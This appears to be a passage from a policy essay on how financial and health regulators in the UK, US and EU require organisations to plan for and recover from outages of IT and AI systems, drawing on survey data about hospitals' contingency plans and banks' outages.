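In January, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked for the major AI and cloud providers to be on the list of critical third parties by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). After the July designations, the committee suggested only that the government might need to consider particular AI firms later (Lewis Silkin, *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime*, 2026). The case for acting sooner has become stronger. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of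 financial firms' high-materiality (most important) systems (Wraight, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, 2026).

The regulators are also consulting until 19 January 2027 on how to recover the cost of overseeing suppliers, according to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026). Banks' customers will probably bear some of that cost eventually, whoever pays it first.

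In May 2026 the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury published a joint statement on the most advanced AI models, but it concerns attackers who use AI more than firms that depend on it. Most of it is about prevention, such as controlling access and repairing software flaws. In the paragraph on recovery, the three bodies tell firms to be able to respond and recover quickly, and refer them to examples of good practice from October 2025. They set no new expectations anywhere in the statement. They also warn firms to manage the risks of repairing flaws faster, which was sensible because many of the outages in November 2025 followed a change.

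### An emergency mode for the data

American hospitals have had to plan for outages for two decades under HIPAA, the federal law on health information. The *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* in the eCFR require a hospital to keep exact, retrievable copies of its electronic records and to have procedures for restoring lost data and a plan for operating in "emergency mode".

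The plan must keep critical processes going "for protection of the security of electronic protected health information", which is narrower than keeping patient care going. A hospital could meet this requirement by keeping its records secure even if its wards struggled to order blood tests. Testing the plan is "addressable", which means a hospital must do it if it is reasonable and appropriate. Otherwise the hospital must record why not and use an equivalent measure if one is reasonable.

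The health department published a proposal for a stricter version in January 2025. As its *HIPAA Security Rule Notice of Proposed Rulemaking to Strengthen Cybersecurity* (2024) describes, the proposal would make nearly every measure compulsory and require written procedures for restoring important systems within 72 hours. Hospitals would also have to rank their systems in order of importance and test their plans for responding to attacks. Suppliers that activated a contingency plan would have to tell hospitals within 24 hours.

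DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, objected that the 72-hour requirement ignores the size and sophistication of an attack. The objection is fair, since the hospital that Larsen and colleagues studied needed about four days, and a firm deadline might tempt a hospital to reconnect machines that are still infected. But the requirement is to have procedures designed to meet the target, so a hospital that prepared well and missed it would not obviously be in breach. A bigger weakness is that the target covers only how long systems are down, and many of the patients at risk are already in hospital on the first day of an outage.

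Organisations do not have to comply with the proposal yet, and the old rule remains in force. The department received nearly 5,000 comments, and more than 100 health systems and other organisations asked it to withdraw the proposal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. The government had planned to finish the rule in May 2026 but now lists it as a "long-term action" for July 2027, as McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports.

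The SAFER guides, a set of self-assessments from ONC, the US government's health technology office, include advice on caring for patients during an outage. ONC's *Contingency Planning* (2025) treats outages as inevitable. Its 13 practices include keeping paper forms, training and testing staff, and having a way to communicate that doesn't depend on the failed system. It also advises hospitals to investigate any unexpected outage that lasts more than 24 hours. The practices concern the loss of electronic records, not of an AI tool, though ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) points to a companion guide that now covers AI.

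The guides are advice, but Medicare cuts payments to hospitals that do not confirm each year that they have completed the self-assessment. A hospital that gives itself poor marks can still truthfully confirm that it completed the assessment.

### Rules written for AI

The EU AI Act is mostly about prevention. Makers of high-risk AI, such as systems that score borrowers or sort emergency patients, must manage its risks, document it and make it suitably accurate. Article 15 lets makers use backup or fail-safe plans to achieve robustness, but does not require them to. Article 14 requires a stop button or similar way for people to bring the system to a halt in a safe state. Under Article 26, an organisation that has reason to think its system presents a serious risk must suspend its use.

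A hospital that uses an AI tool to sort emergency patients could have a legal duty to switch it off at once, but the Act does not specify who should then sort the patients. Although the Act requires trained people to oversee the tool, two overseers could not replace it on a busy night.

EU negotiators provisionally agreed on 7 May 2026 to defer the main duties to December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In July, Shelby noted that the deal still needed formal adoption.

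The voluntary American NIST AI Risk Management Framework covers recovery more fully than the AI Act. It divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, and puts most of its advice on response and recovery under managing. It recommends procedures for recovering from unforeseen risks and a way to override or switch off a system that misbehaves. Its advice on governing includes contingency plans for failures in high-risk AI from outside suppliers. An organisation that followed the whole framework would be better prepared for an outage than one that did only what the AI Act requires.

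### Plans on paper and plans in use

A common objection to such rules is that organisations write the plan and do nothing more. The best evidence on this is the 2015 survey of American hospitals, though the answers were self-reported and the inspectors did not check them.

| Hospitals that reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Having a written plan for losing electronic records | 95% |
| Covering all four legal requirements that the inspectors examined | 68% |
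| Testing the plan with exercises | 45% |
| Testing their alternate site at least every three months | 25% |

Twelve years after the government issued the rule, nearly all hospitals had a plan, but fewer than half had practised it. Similarly, 99% kept backups, but only 83% had a written backup plan. Enforcement probably explains some of the gap. The office that enforces HIPAA told the inspectors that it did not select these plans for review and had received no complaints that would prompt an investigation. Breaches of patient data did trigger reviews, so hospitals had more reason to worry about a leak than about having to work on paper for a week.

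Cost is a more serious objection for small hospitals. The 2025 proposal could cost the organisations it covers $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next several years, according to Alston & Bird (2025). In the 2015 survey, small hospitals were already less likely than large ones to have a read-only copy of their records or a second site. Yet many small hospitals are rural, and the rural ones most need their own fallback.

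The proposal made this harder by combining cheap recovery measures with encryption, network changes and yearly security tests, and the cheap measures stalled along with the rest of the package. Two hours of practice a year for 200 clinical staff would cost about £12,000 at the £30 an hour used earlier, so a short rule requiring only drills and usable forms would be much easier to defend.

Tolerances measured in hours also don't account for wrong answers, as in Shelby's example of the lender. Under the FCA's definition, a firm must measure its tolerance in time but may add other relevant measures, which could include an error rate. The practical obstacle may be inside firms. Shelby observes that one department usually checks whether AI is accurate and fair while another plans for outages, and that the two rarely share a list of the firm's AI systems. Regulators could ask to see an error limit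 for each important service that depends on AI, without waiting for a new law.

There seems to be no study of whether any of these rules has shortened outages. The American inspectors found that 59% of hospitals had experienced an unplanned outage of their electronic records in the previous year, and that about a quarter of those, or roughly one hospital in seven overall, had delayed patients' care. There is no comparable figure for hospitals without the rule. DORA requires firms to report major incidents, which should produce much better data. But for many firms, reporting began on the same day as the other duties, so supervisors have no earlier record for comparison.

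British banks offer a better chance of an answer. In March 2025 the Treasury Committee published figures showing that nine large banks and building societies had suffered 158 IT failures and at least 803 hours of outage in just over two years, an average of about five hours per failure. The deadline for staying within impact tolerances fell at the end of that month, so new figures from the same firms would show whether their outages have become shorter since.
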